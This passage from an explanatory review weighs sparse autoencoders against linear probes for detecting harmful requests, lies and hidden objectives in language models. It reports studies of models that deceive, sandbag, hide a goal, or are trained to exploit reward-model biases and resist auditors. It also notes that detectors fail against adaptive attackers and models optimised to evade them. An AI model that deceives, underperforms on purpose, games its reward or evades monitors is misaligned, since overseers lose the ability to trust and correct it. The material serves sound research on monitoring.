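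Smith and colleagues tested this in 2025 on Gemma 2 9B, one of Google's open models. They trained detectors to recognise harmful requests, using harmful prompts from HarmBench, a safety benchmark, and harmless ones from Alpaca, an instruction dataset. They added jailbreaks, which are texts designed to make a model comply, to some of the harmful requests. They also made some harmful-looking prompts innocent, for example by asking only how many words the harmful text contains. The hardest test used prompts from other datasets, with two jailbreaks and two kinds of innocent rewording that were absent from the training data. The training set had 4,046 examples and this test had 3,850.

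The ordinary linear probe was almost perfect, with an AUROC of 1.0 on the training data and about 0.999 on the new data. Single latents generally failed to fit even the training data. About twenty latents together did fit it, and they also did well on further examples from the same source, but they lost more accuracy than the linear probe on the new data. The researchers had predicted the opposite. Training the SAEs further on conversations closed only about half of the gap.

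Part of the problem was apparently that the SAE's reconstruction lost information needed for monitoring. When Smith and colleagues trained a linear probe on the reconstruction ĥ instead of the activation h, its score fell by about 0.002 on familiar data but by 0.048 on the new data. This probe could use the whole reconstruction, so the drop did not come from restricting it to a few latents.

Because the linear probe was nearly perfect, the SAE probes could at best match it. The linear probe also benefited from the SAE. In an early version of the experiment, one of the latents that best separated the two groups seemed to respond to question marks, which led the researchers to notice that only the harmless dataset contained questions. They removed such differences from the data, which a linear probe would presumably have exploited. Smith and colleagues still decided to give basic SAE research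 a lower priority, based on other groups' negative results as well as their own.

### Does the result hold across many tasks?

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) used a much broader set of 113 yes-or-no classification tasks. These included recognising basketball players and guessing whether a headline had appeared on a newspaper's front page. The main experiments again used Gemma 2 9B.

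Kantamneni and colleagues tested whether adding SAE probes to five standard methods would improve results. The five included logistic regression, a common way to fit a linear probe. For each task, they picked the method with the best validation score and measured its AUROC on separate test data, once with SAE probes among the candidates and once without. With plenty of balanced data, SAE probes had the best validation score on 14 of the 113 tasks, but including them made the average test result slightly worse. This can happen because a method sometimes does well in validation by luck.

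Restricting a probe to sensible concepts, as SAE probes do, should help most when the training data is poor. Kantamneni and colleagues tested this by cutting the training data to as few as two examples, varying the share of positive examples from 5% to 95%, and flipping up to half of the labels. SAE probes had no meaningful average advantage in any of these conditions. They also generalized worse than logistic regression on eight tasks with altered test data, such as prompts in another language.

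The choice of baseline mattered a lot. Researchers at Anthropic had reported a slight advantage for SAE probes that used each latent's highest activity anywhere in the prompt. When Kantamneni and colleagues did the same with their SAE probes, the share of tasks those probes won rose from 2.2% to 19.6%. But the ordinary probes still used only the last token. When they could use the whole prompt too, the SAE probes' share fell to 8.7%.

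One finding is more favourable to latents. About a quarter of the labels in a well-known dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences seem to be wrong, judging by a majority vote of three language models. On the mislabelled sentences, a single latent for ungrammatical text did considerably better than a logistic regression trained on the faulty labels, presumably because the SAE learned the latent without labels. However, the two had about the same accuracy over all sentences, so the latent must have done worse on the correctly labelled ones.

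The results also give little reason to think that sparser SAEs would do better, although sparsity is supposed to make each latent represent a single concept. SAEs with more active latents per token made better probes, and so did larger sets of latents. Across eight SAE designs from 2023 and 2024, newer designs showed no statistically significant improvement.

### Lies in Gemma 2 27B

In *Beyond Liars' Bench*, Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026) compared ordinary and SAE-based lie detectors at the same layer of Gemma 2 27B. They trained probes on 1,000 examples from a dataset of fabrications, omissions and exaggerations, and tested them on four other kinds of lie. One set of probes took the activations as input, and the other took the output of an SAE with 131,072 latents. The SAE probes apparently used all the latents, so this experiment compares two representations and does not test small sets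 of latents.

The table gives AUROCs. The middle columns are for logistic regression trained on the 1,000 examples. The last two columns are for probes trained on half of a test set and tested on the other half.

| Kind of lie | Activations | SAE | Activations, same kind of lie in training | SAE, same kind of lie in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claiming a false identity, such as being human | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
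| Denying knowledge of the user's gender | 0.51 | 0.46 | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| Choosing a wrong answer in a harmful context | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| Denying hazardous knowledge | 0.35 | 0.31 | 0.79 | 0.76 |

In the middle columns, both representations are near or below chance on three of the four kinds of lie, so these results give no reason to prefer either. The last two columns are more informative because most of these probes worked to some extent. In those columns, the two representations never differ by more than 0.03. Moustafa and colleagues did not test whether these differences are statistically significant.

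The probes in the last two columns also read different activations, taken after the follow-up question "Was your last response deceptive?" with the answer "No" already filled in. Probes that read the same kind of activations but were trained on the original 1,000 examples scored only 0.41 to 0.58, so most of the improvement came from more suitable training data. The improvement was about as large with the SAE as without it.

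### Can a pure latent stand for the wrong concept?

A detector that uses a single-concept latent can still rely on a spurious correlation, because the concept may be irrelevant to the behaviour. Kantamneni and colleagues found a latent that separated AI-written from human text with an AUROC of 0.82, although it responded mainly to punctuation. In that dataset, the AI's texts were more likely to end in a full stop and the human texts in a space. Another latent responded to strings of numbers and identified headlines from Barack Obama's presidency with an AUROC of 0.78. A procedure that picks latents by how well they separate the training examples will pick these two.

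Smith and colleagues give this as one of four possible reasons for their negative result. The other three are that harmful intent isn't a simple combination of a few concepts, that the SAE learned the relevant concepts badly, and that it missed some of them. The researchers suspect a mixture. Better SAEs could fix bad or missing latents, but no SAE could represent harmful intent as a simple combination of a few concepts if it isn't one.

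A person who reads the labels could reject the punctuation latent at once. Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher, made a related point in the online discussion of the DeepMind study, arguing that even a perfect SAE might not lead to sparse probes that generalize much better than ordinary ones. In his view, the experiment tested whether classifiers generalize better when they depend on only a few concepts, and the arguments for expecting this had been fairly weak. A fair test would let a person choose which latents to include based on their understanding of them. Marks and his co-authors had done this earlier with a classifier of people's biographies, excluding latents to remove its reliance on gender without labelled examples that isolated gender.

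One of the DeepMind researchers answered that a slightly worse result would have been fine, but that such a clear gap suggested the SAEs had failed to find the right concepts. Another participant doubted that the problem Marks had in mind would arise often in practice, since a team could put the same effort into collecting examples that separate the real signal from the spurious one. The disagreement therefore depends partly on whether a team can collect such examples. The biography task does not settle this, because simply deleting gendered words worked well there, and Marks accepted that the task had been easier than he had thought.

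Two experiments come close to the test that Marks wanted, using language models in place of a person. Kantamneni and colleagues took three tasks on which SAE probes had performed poorly on new data. One language model described the eight latents that best separated the training examples, and another ranked them by relevance. Keeping only the most relevant latent raised the AUROC by 0.024 on one task and 0.052 on another, while the third task seemed to need all eight. These gains were small compared with the drop in the probes' performance on new data.

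In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) found a larger benefit without using SAE latents. They split the activations of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B into principal components, which are perpendicular directions ordered by how much the data vary along them. They had a language model read the examples at both ends of each of the first 100 components, describe the contrast, and rate how useful it would be for detecting deception in other settings. They then trained a probe on role-played deception, using only the 19 components with the top rating.

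The selection raised AUROC from the ordinary probe's 0.71 to 0.88 on reports that concealed insider trading, and from 0.61 to 0.66 on sandbagging (deliberate underperformance). It made little difference on a third test set, where the ordinary probe already scored 0.87. The experiment covers one model and one training set, but it supports Marks's belief that readable labels can improve a detector.

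This is weaker evidence for pure units, because principal components capture variance and the method does not optimise for purity. No component scored above 6 out of 10, and the language model described even some of the top-rated ones as noisy. A rough description was apparently enough to filter out some of the misleading directions.

### Why does a latent with a clean label miss cases?

Reading the texts that activate a latent does not reveal the cases it misses. For example, Kantamneni and colleagues found that a latent labelled "mentions of living rooms" detected the phrase "living room" with an AUROC of 0.99 in English sentences, but only 0.64 after translation into French. When they tried the phrase in 15 other languages, the latent was most active in English and did not activate at all in French. Its label correctly described the texts that activated it, but should have specified the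 language.

Another cause is feature absorption, where specific latents fire in place of a general one, as in the mammal example. No SAE in *A is for Absorption* matched a linear probe at recognising the first letters of words. Latents in the sparser SAEs tended to have few false alarms but many misses, while those in the less sparse SAEs tended to have many false alarms but few misses.

Absorption could also explain why a set of latents does well on familiar data and worse on new data. Suppose an SAE has a general latent for harmful requests, but its latents for poisons, weapons and malware have absorbed the general direction. If the training examples cover only poisons and weapons, a sparse probe will probably select those two latents and perhaps the general one. It will miss requests for malware. An ordinary probe may catch them, because the shared direction is still present in the activation.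 This would fit the pattern in the DeepMind study, although Smith and colleagues didn't establish that absorption caused it.

A latent may also seem insensitive because people have misunderstood its label. *The Secret Agenda* (2025) describes a game in which models plainly lied. Latents with automatic labels such as "deception and betrayal" and "deception and manipulation" were inactive during most of the lies, and only one, for secrecy in interactions, activated reliably. The inactive latents may well detect text about deception, like the film dialogue that activated similar latents in Claude 3 Sonnet, rather than the model's own lying. The experimenters also chose latents by their labels, so other latents might have done better.

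### How well do ordinary probes detect deception?

The datasets that Yoo and Skapars used come from Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation. In *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*, Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) tested probes in situations where a model may have a motive to lie, such as playing a trader who has used inside information. One of these probes read the activations after the follow-up question about deception, and Moustafa and colleagues cite it as separating deceptive from control responses almost perfectly. The Apollo researchers also tried SAE probes, but Smith and colleagues report that the linear probes did better.

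Probes do not always come close to this. With the smaller Llama model, Yoo and Skapars got AUROCs of 0.87 to 0.95 when they trained and tested a probe on the same kind of deception, and lower ones when the kinds differed. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, found that existing deception probes raise false alarms on honest responses and rely on spurious correlations. Their best single probe for all types of deception improved the AUROC by 0.032, while choosing the best probe for each type in hindsight improved it by 0.108. If deception is several different things, a single pure "deception" unit may be the wrong goal even for a perfect SAE.

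The wording of the prompt can also affect how well probes work. Natarajan and colleagues attribute about 71% of the variation in their probes' performance to the instructions used to create the training activations. Tillman and Mossing (2025), in *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring*, recommend asking the model about the behaviour and then probing its activations, if the extra computation is acceptable.

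Labelled examples of real misbehaviour may be very scarce, either because a model rarely misbehaves or because it does so only when it expects to get away with it. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, studied probes trained on one to ten positive examples. For honesty, they used a benchmark that checks what a model believes and then pressures it to say something else. For example, the model may know when the Eiffel Tower was finished, but the user says their boss gave a different date and tells the model to agree. The probes read the activations of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B.

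With so few dishonest examples, training on all 340 available honest ones worked better than training on an equally small number. For the five best probes, this raised the AUROC by 0.055 on average, and sensitivity at a 1% false-positive rate by 3.4 percentage points. On a spam-detection task, the gains were 0.045 and 9.3 points. Adding spam emails written by a language model helped about as much as doubling the number of real ones, but adding too many made most types of probe worse. SAE probes kept improving.

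These results make a shortage of positive examples a weaker reason to use SAEs, because abundant harmless examples can partly make up for it. But spam is an easy concept for a modern model, as Tyagi and Heimersheim acknowledge, and the gain in sensitivity was modest for honesty.

### A hundred lies in a million responses

Whether a detector is good enough depends on how rare the behaviour is. If a model gives a million responses and 100 are deceptive, a detector with 95% sensitivity and a 1% false-positive rate catches 95 of them. It also wrongly flags 9,999 of the other 999,900 responses, so fewer than 1% of the responses it flags are deceptive.

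In general, if s is the sensitivity, f the false-positive rate and p the share of responses that are deceptive, then

share of alarms that are real = s·p / (s·p + f·(1 − p))

When p is tiny, the harmless responses make up most of the sum unless f is tiny too. The table shows the results for the same million responses at other error rates.

| Sensitivity | False-positive rate | Lies caught | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
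|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 1% | 95 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| 100% | 1% | 100 | 9,999 | 1.0% |
| 95% | 0.1% | 95 | about 1,000 | 9% |
| 95% | 0.01% | 95 | about 100 | 49% |
| 50% | 0.01% | 50 | about 100 | 33% |

Perfect sensitivity hardly increases the share of alarms that are real, while cutting the false-positive rate a hundredfold makes about half of them real. The detector in the last row would raise few false alarms but miss half of the lies.

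A detector with a very high AUROC can still raise many false alarms. The DeepMind probe's AUROC on new data, which looked close to perfect, was roughly 0.999. At that level, a random harmless response has a 0.1% chance of scoring above a random deceptive one, so among a million harmless responses, an average of about 1,000 would score above each deceptive one.

The tolerable number of false alarms depends on what happens after an alarm. If a person spends five minutes checking each one, the 10,094 alarms in the first row take about 840 hours, or nearly nine hours for every lie caught. That may be worth it if a single lie could be catastrophic. A second automatic check could reduce the work, but only if it doesn't make the same mistakes as the first.

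This calculation does not use the units' purity. A weighted sum of thousands of mixed neurons is a better monitor than a latent with a clean label if it misses fewer lies and raises no more false alarms. A unit's measured purity also changes with the base rate. A detector with 95% sensitivity and a 1% false-positive rate would be right in 95 of every 96 alarms on a balanced test set like Tyagi and Heimersheim's, which is a purity of 99%. Its purity among the million responses is 0.9%.

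Verifying a low false-positive rate also takes a lot of data. To be 95% confident that the rate is below 1 in 10,000, a team needs about 30,000 harmless responses with no false alarms, because 0.9999^30,000 is about 5%. The DeepMind study's test on new data had 3,850 examples in total, too few for this. Harmless responses are easy to collect, so a developer could test both SAE latents and ordinary probes on many more. But the test would be informative only if the responses resembled those the monitor will later see.

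## Would purer features stop detectors failing on new data?

A detector that works on its developers' test set can still fail on the data it is used on. Purer units should help if it fails because it reads mixed units, which respond to several features. It can also fail because its training examples were too narrow, its probe design doesn't suit the new inputs, or its label doesn't describe one definite behaviour. Several studies from 2026 let us roughly distinguish these causes, and mixed units are rarely the best explanation.

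### What does a successful probe show?

Olah gives the example of networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, which reliably develop a unit that detects dog heads. The layer just before that unit has detectors for dog snouts, dog fur and eyes. A linear probe on this earlier layer would also find a "dog detector", because these parts together predict a dog head very accurately. The layer may contain only features for the parts, which the probe combines into a dog-head detector.

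A probe's success shows that a layer has enough information to predict a label, but not that the network represents the label as a feature. The difference matters a lot for explaining how the network recognises dogs, but often not for just finding them. A photo app can use the probe on holiday pictures, because a snout, a coat and an eye in those pictures nearly always belong to a head. The probe would go wrong on a page from a grooming catalogue that shows them in three separate close-ups.

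The snout, fur and eye units in this example can all be perfectly pure. The mistake comes from how the probe combines them, and from training data in which that combination always gave the right answer.

### Deception that always comes with role-play

The same thing can happen to a deception probe. Suppose that a model has one pure feature for deception and one for role-play, with directions of length 1 at right angles to each other. Let d and r be their strengths, each either 0 or 1. In the training data, every deceptive example is also role-play, and no honest example is. Leaving out the offset, the probe's score is

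w_d d + w_r r

This is w_d + w_r for every deceptive training example and 0 for every honest one, so the training data determine only the sum of the weights. Suppose the weights must sum to 1 for the best fit. Researchers usually regularise a probe, meaning they penalise large weights to prevent overfitting, and a common penalty is proportional to w_d² + w_r². This expression is smallest when both weights are 1/2, where it equals 1/2, compared with 1 for a probe that uses deception alone. The regularised probe therefore weights the two features equally.

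| Example | In the training data? | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Honest, no role-play | yes | 0 |
| Deceptive role-play | yes | 1 |
| Deceptive, no role-play | no | 0.5 |
| Honest role-play | no | 0.5 |

No threshold can catch the deception in the third row without also flagging the harmless role-play in the fourth. The probe has an AUROC of 1 on the training data and 0.5 on these two new kinds of example.

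Purer features would not help here, because both features are already pure and do not overlap. Each latent separates the training examples perfectly, so a sparse probe that picks one SAE latent would have no basis for choosing between them. There are two obvious ways to break the tie.

One remedy is to find the latent labelled "role-play" and delete it. The score then depends on d alone, and the detector classifies all four rows correctly. This works only if someone notices the latent and suspects that it is misleading. The latent must also carry none of the deception signal, and the role-play signal must not be spread across other latents, such as those for pirates or fictional villains. This remedy does benefit from purity, sensitivity and completeness.

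It can tolerate some missed cases, though. Suppose the latent fires on only 70% of the role-play examples, and the researcher subtracts its contribution from the activations and retrains the probe. In 70% of the deceptive examples, the activations now represent deception without role-play, so deception predicts the label better than role-play does. With light regularisation, the probe will rely almost entirely on deception.

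The other remedy is to add examples that separate the two features. Honest role-play is enough, so no new cases of deception are needed. Let p be the share of honest role-play examples in the new training set, and suppose that training minimises the average squared error plus λ(w_d² + w_r²). The equal-weights probe is off by 1/2 on each of these examples, so its total is p/4 + λ/2. The probe that uses only the deception feature makes no errors, so its total is just the penalty, λ. This is the lower total when p exceeds 2λ, so if λ is 0.01, just over 2% is enough. The best probe lies between the two and gives more weight to the deception feature as p grows.

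New examples can also break correlations that nobody has identified. If role-play in the training data always came with exclamation marks, adding honest role-play with exclamation marks would deal with both, while deleting latents would require a second deletion. But deleting a latent takes no new data, and reading latents may be how researchers discover the problem. Letting an algorithm choose the latents seems to lose this advantage, as SAE probes generalised worse than ordinary ones in the DeepMind and Kantamneni comparisons.

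### Lying like a pirate

Superficial differences between honest and deceptive examples are common in real datasets. In *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, Kumar (2026) trained probes on four sizes of Google's Gemma 3, from 1 to 27 billion parameters. The models answered 1,000 factual questions, once with a system prompt to answer honestly and once with a prompt to answer falsely. Kumar then tested the probes on answers in eight new styles, such as pirate talk, poetry and sarcasm.

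| Model size | AUROC, no added style | Average AUROC, eight styles |
|---|---|---|
| 1B | 1.000 | 0.652 |
| 4B | 1.000 | 0.759 |
| 12B | 1.000 | 0.609 |
| 27B | 0.993 | 0.485 |

Kumar argues that the probes relied on slight differences in style between the honest and false answers. Bigger models follow style instructions more faithfully, so they erase more of these differences. To test this, Kumar added four of the styles to the training data and tested on the other four. The average AUROC on the unseen styles was 0.979 for the 4B model and 0.983 for the 27B model. Kumar concludes that the failure came entirely from narrow training data.

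For the 27B model, this overstates what the added styles did. The second experiment read activations from layer 34, while the first had used layer 27. A probe trained without any added styles scored 0.485 on the four unseen styles at layer 27 and 0.921 at layer 34. About seven eighths of the recovery therefore happened without the extra training data, apparently because of the change of layer. A developer could not have used the original data to choose between the layers, because probes at both scored nearly perfectly on it. The choice of layer is part of the probe's design, and here it helped more than the extra training data did.

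It is also unclear what these probes detected. In 29–41% of the supposedly deceptive examples, the model gave the correct answer despite the instruction to lie. The probes distinguished these examples from honest ones about as well as they distinguished real lies, with AUROCs of 0.998 and 1.000 for the 27B model. They seem to detect that the model has been told to lie, although Kumar does not rule out that they detect an intention to deceive. They do not just measure the model's uncertainty about its next word, since removing the part of the score that could be predicted from that uncertainty lowered the AUROC by at most 0.004.

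Kumar also argues that no single direction captures deception, partly because a probe restricted to the first principal component had an AUROC of only 0.61 to 0.80, while one with five components reached 0.91 to 0.99. This is weak evidence, because the direction of greatest variation may not be the one that separates lies from honest answers. An ordinary linear probe also uses a single direction, and Kumar's linear probes were almost perfect on the data they were trained for.

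The better evidence comes from testing each probe on other kinds of deception. These are the AUROCs for the 27B model:

| Trained on | Instructed false answers | Role-played deception | Answers that contradict the model's beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructed false answers | 1.00 | 0.46 | 0.15 |
| Role-played deception | 0.77 | 1.00 | 0.22 |
| Answers that contradict the model's beliefs | 0.40 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

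An AUROC of 0.15 is much worse than guessing, because the probe ranks most lies below most honest answers. The signal it uses is therefore informative in both datasets, but its relationship to lying is reversed in the second. This time, retraining each probe at the layer that worked best for the test data lowered the AUROC by about 0.03 on average. The model may represent these kinds of deception separately, in which case a detector would need several directions, however pure each one was. Alternatively, each probe may rely on a different quirk of its dataset, and more varied data could fix the problem.

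### Do readable directions transfer better?

Yoo and Skapars improved a deception probe by keeping only the principal components that a language model judged relevant. They also trained a probe on labelled examples from each of the three new datasets, using only the first 100 principal components of the original dataset. Each new probe did better on its dataset than the original probe. Those components therefore contained the information needed, and a linear probe could read it from mixed directions, but the original probe had learned the wrong weights.

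They also searched for components that transfer, adding one at a time and keeping those that most improved the result on labelled examples from the new dataset. With 8 to 15 components on average, a probe whose weights came only from the old data reached 0.93 on concealed insider trading and 0.83 on deliberate underperformance. The full probe had scored 0.71 and 0.61. The components to which the original probe gave the most weight did no better than the full probe. This fits the role-play example, where the training data give no reason to prefer the direction that matters. (The old dataset did consist of role-play scenarios, but so did its honest examples, so role-play itself was not the misleading cue.)

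Yoo and Skapars compared the principal components with the directions in an SAE's dictionary and found that the earlier components resembled SAE directions more closely than the later ones did. They took this as a reason to expect that people could describe the first 100 components. But the probes never used SAE latents, so the study does not show whether purer directions would have transferred better. A direct test would repeat the selection with latents in place of the components.

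The descriptions were a useful but unreliable guide to which components would help on new data. One component contrasted denying or deflecting with giving details. The language model gave it the top rating as a guide to deception elsewhere, 6 out of 10, and the search chose it for two of the new datasets. Another contrasted talk of illness and leave with project updates. It received only 3 out of 10, but the search chose it for the same two datasets. Its description may have missed something, or the component may have helped by cancelling a misleading cue in the others. Either way, deleting components based on their descriptions would have removed a useful one.

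The original training set had only 172 deceptive and 59 honest responses, so narrow data seems the most likely cause of the failure. Readable directions closed 78% of the gap between the original probe and the search on insider trading, but only 25% on deliberate underperformance.

### Long inputs

Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, describe a failure that comes mainly from a probe's design. Their probes detect requests for help with cyberattacks in the prompts that users send to Gemini, Google's commercial model. Probes trained on short prompts did badly on long ones. A common design scores each of the n tokens and takes the average:

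score = (1/n) Σⱼ w·hⱼ

Even a perfectly pure unit fails with this formula. Suppose a latent for cyberattacks has the value 10 on the 20 tokens that describe an attack and 0 on all others, and the threshold is 1. In a 100-token prompt, the average is 2 and the probe raises an alarm. If the same 20 tokens appear in a 10,000-token prompt, the average is 0.02 and the probe misses them.

An attention probe replaces the plain average with a weighted one and learns which tokens to weight more heavily. This helps less in a long prompt, because the many harmless tokens can still hold most of the weight. If each harmful token gets 150 times the weight of a harmless one, the 20 harmful tokens have 97% of the total weight in the short prompt but only 23% in the long one. Kramár and colleagues found that this design raised too many false alarms on long inputs.

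One of their remedies, MultiMax, uses several learned scoring functions and adds up the highest token score from each. In the example, the highest score is 10 however long the prompt is. Another remedy averages scores over windows of ten neighbouring tokens and takes the highest average.

Taking the highest score makes false alarms more likely on longer prompts, because every extra token is another chance of one. If 1 in 100,000 harmless tokens crosses the threshold, independently of the others, a 100-token prompt has a 0.1% chance of a false alarm, while a 100,000-token prompt has a 63% chance. Averaging over windows of tokens reduces the effect of isolated ones. A purer unit could also help, if purity meant fewer stray activations.

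Kramár and colleagues found that training on long prompts, the obvious alternative, cost more than ten times as much for similar results. They conclude that broad generalisation requires both a suitable design and varied training data. Errors fell further when a language model handled the 8% of cases the probe was least certain about. None of these methods did much against attackers who adapt to the detector, and detectors can also weaken when a model is optimised against them.

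### Lies that nobody asked for

Most deception datasets consist of prompted deception, in which somebody tells the model to lie. Developers would usually worry more about spontaneous deception, in which the model misleads people without being told to. Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026) tested linear probes on both in *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*. In their scenarios, the model plays an AI system that knows something awkward, such as that a museum's prized vase is probably a fake, and a user asks a question to which this is relevant.

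Prompted lies were easy to detect. The AUROC, here the chance that a lie scores above a truthful answer in the same scenario, was between 0.90 and 1.00 for two sizes of Meta's Llama. For spontaneous lies, it was much lower:

| Model | Probe trained on the model's own answers | Probe trained on answers by people or other models |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.61 | 0.54 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.72 | 0.53 |

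At the researchers' threshold, the detector flagged 9% of the 8B model's spontaneous lies and 2% of the 70B model's. The overall AUROCs of 0.94 and 0.98 barely reflect this because spontaneous lies were rare, making up about 4% of the 70B model's deceptive answers (122 of 2,928). A detector that was perfect on prompted lies and did no better than chance on spontaneous ones would still have an overall AUROC of about 0.98.

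One likely cause is that the training data consisted largely of prompted lies. But the labels are also a problem, because many of the spontaneous "lies" were omissions, euphemisms or selective framing, and some weren't clearly lies at all. In one scenario, a religious leader asks whether his community's donation shipments are safe, and the AI knows that explosives have passed through its checkpoint undetected. The answer labelled deceptive reports this in nearly the same words as the truthful one, and the detector scored both 0.09. Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues therefore don't consider the result strong evidence that the detector is broken. Even a pure feature for lying might not separate these two answers.

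Nobody has shown that mixed units caused the misses, but the experiment does not rule this out. Success on prompted lies shows that a linear probe can read that signal, but the model may not have a separate signal for its own omissions.

More examples of spontaneous deception would help settle this, but they are hard to get. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) had few scenarios in which Llama 3.1 70B made something up unprompted. It omits a planned analysis of distortion, a third kind of deception besides fabrication and omission, because spontaneous examples were too difficult to produce. A language model wrote the scenarios and another labelled the answers, so the examples may be unrealistic and some labels may be wrong.

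### Does the model believe what it denies?

Researchers can also train a model to lie, which gives them many lies without any instruction in the prompt. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) point out in *Did you lie?* that such models may not be lying, because a lie is commonly defined as a false statement that the speaker believes to be false. A model trained to claim that the sky is green might come to believe it, or might produce the sentence as a reflex. Cooney and colleagues examined seven families of models that others had trained to hide something, and found little evidence that most of these models believed the opposite of what they said.

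Cooney and colleagues, at the UK's AI Security Institute, then trained 13 models that mention the hidden fact in their written reasoning but deny it in their answers. One of them assumes its user is a woman. It uses feminine endings when she asks for a French translation of a sentence about herself, but it denies knowing her gender. All three detectors below did much worse on these models than on models that had been told to lie.

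| Detector | AUROC, told to lie | AUROC, trained to lie |
|---|---|---|
| Probe trained on true and false statements | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Probe that reads the reply to "Did you lie?" | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Classifier based on yes/no answers to unrelated questions | 0.93 | 0.62 |

The last detector had the largest drop, and mixed units can't explain it because this detector uses only the probabilities of the model's answers, not its activations. The researchers also gave ordinary models the same secret about the user's gender in a prompt. The first and third detectors did badly on these models too, so this kind of lie was apparently too different from their training data. The "Did you lie?" probe still scored at least 0.90, which suggests that fine-tuning caused its earlier drop.

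*Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies et al., 2026) did much better on many of the same models with broader training data. Its dataset has 163,016 transcripts from 28 sources. In most transcripts, a user follows up the model's first answer with a question such as "Did you answer accurately?" The dataset includes all four combinations of true and false first answers with true and false replies. The label depends on the model's reply to the follow-up, so a probe cannot succeed just by recognising that the first answer was false. This applies, on a large scale, the remedy of adding examples that separate two features. The researchers also balanced the labels and controlled for transcript length.

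Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues tested probes on seven of the types of model from the earlier study and one new type. For five of the eight, the AUROC was between 0.90 and 0.997. The two models with a secret about the user's gender gave 0.81 and 0.83, and one that deliberately does badly at maths gave 0.63. The comparison with the earlier results is inexact, because the researchers kept only denials whose written reasoning, according to a monitor, fitted the label. A much simpler method, which asks the model whether it lied and measures its probability of admitting it, did as well as the probes, with a median AUROC of 0.913 compared with 0.908 for the most complex probe.

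None of the probes used SAE latents, so broader data improved detection without purer units. It isn't known whether latents would have added anything. The researchers tested four probe designs on AI agents instructed to pursue a hidden side task, from linear probes to a small network that reads many layers and tokens at once. The choice of design made little difference on most of the larger models, where scores were within 0.05 AUROC of each other. The exception was Kimi K3, where the two designs that combine many tokens and layers reached 0.98 and the linear probes 0.89. Results kept improving with more training data, up to the full 153,000 examples.

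These side tasks were still prompted. A test closer to spontaneous deception used 90 politically sensitive questions on which models developed in China often make false statements. The AUROC was at least 0.98 on all but the smallest model. But the test included only answers that a judge had rated as clearly false or clearly truthful. Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues had also limited their target to statements that the model believes to be false, which excludes misleading but true statements. This makes the target better defined but leaves out many of the omissions and euphemisms that the Llama detectors missed.

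The remaining failures may depend more on what the model believes at a given moment. For the model that does badly at maths, the AUROC rose from 0.63 to 0.93 once the conversation contained an example of the behaviour, perhaps because the model was otherwise unaware of it. The new model steers business customers towards a fictional cloud provider but behaves normally with free users, and it denies having a hidden goal to both groups. At a 2% false-positive rate, the probe flagged 94% of the denials to business customers and 2% of those to free users. The researchers suggest that the persona for free users may sincerely believe it has no hidden goal. If so, the probe was right not to flag those denials as lies, but an auditor with a free account would still have missed the goal.

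## Does finding an unknown hidden objective require features that can be named?

Researchers train a probe on labelled examples, and nobody can label examples of an objective that nobody has thought of.

A general lie detector only partly solves this problem. Suppose an auditor asks a model whether it has a hidden goal, and a probe flags the answer "no" as a lie. The auditor now knows that the model has a hidden goal, but not what it is. The auditor could ask about possible goals one by one, but that would help only if they thought of the right one.

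An SAE can be trained without labels, and people can read descriptions of its latents. Searching for unknown objectives therefore seems like a use that might require pure, nameable units.

### Concepts as inputs and as outputs

Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that SAEs are better suited to discovering unknown concepts than to acting on known ones. In most of the experiments where SAEs lost to simpler tools, researchers had chosen the concept in advance. For example, Kantamneni and colleagues chose "basketball player" and then built detectors for it. SAEs did well in experiments that produced the concept as a result.

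In one such success, researchers trained an SAE on numerical representations of news headlines, selected the latents that best predicted reader engagement, and had a language model describe them. Each description became a hypothesis about what attracts readers. More of these hypotheses were statistically significant than those from other methods, such as asking a language model directly, and human raters found them more helpful. What they revealed was "unknown" only in a modest sense, since a researcher may know what surprise is without knowing that surprising headlines get more clicks.

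Peng and colleagues think that precise latents help. They cite an experiment in which a model wrote a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". A latent for "rabbit" was active before the model started the second line, which ended in "rabbit", suggesting that the model had planned the rhyme. A latent for animals in general would not have shown whether it had.

They also point out that an unreliable latent does less harm in discovery than in detection. Once researchers have used a latent to form the hypothesis that headlines about protests attract readers, they can label all such headlines themselves and test the hypothesis directly, so it no longer matters that the latent missed some.

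This check catches wrong suggestions, but if no latent in the dictionary suggests the right concept, there is no hypothesis to test. The headline researchers could also use engagement figures to choose which latents to read. An auditor with a million latents and no such figures needs another way to narrow them down.

### A model trained to please its graders

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, by Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, describes a game that Anthropic ran to test auditing tools. One group of researchers trained a model to have a hidden objective, and four teams who knew nothing about the training tried to uncover the objective.

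Developers often train chatbots with a second model, called a reward model, which imitates human raters by scoring the chatbot's answers. The objective of the model in the game, a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku, was to do whatever it believed reward models would score highly, even if it knew users would not want it.

The researchers first trained the model on invented documents about a fictional Oxford study. According to these documents, reward models have 52 biases, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate. The researchers then trained the model to exploit 47 of the biases, including one that penalises any admission that such flaws affect a chatbot's behaviour. They also trained it to resist attempts to make it reveal its hidden objective.

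There is good evidence that the model had a general objective rather than 47 separate habits. It also exploited the other five biases, which the training had never rewarded. When a prompt included a news article about a completely new bias, the model sometimes exploited that one too, while the original Claude 3.5 Haiku hardly ever did.

### How the four teams fared

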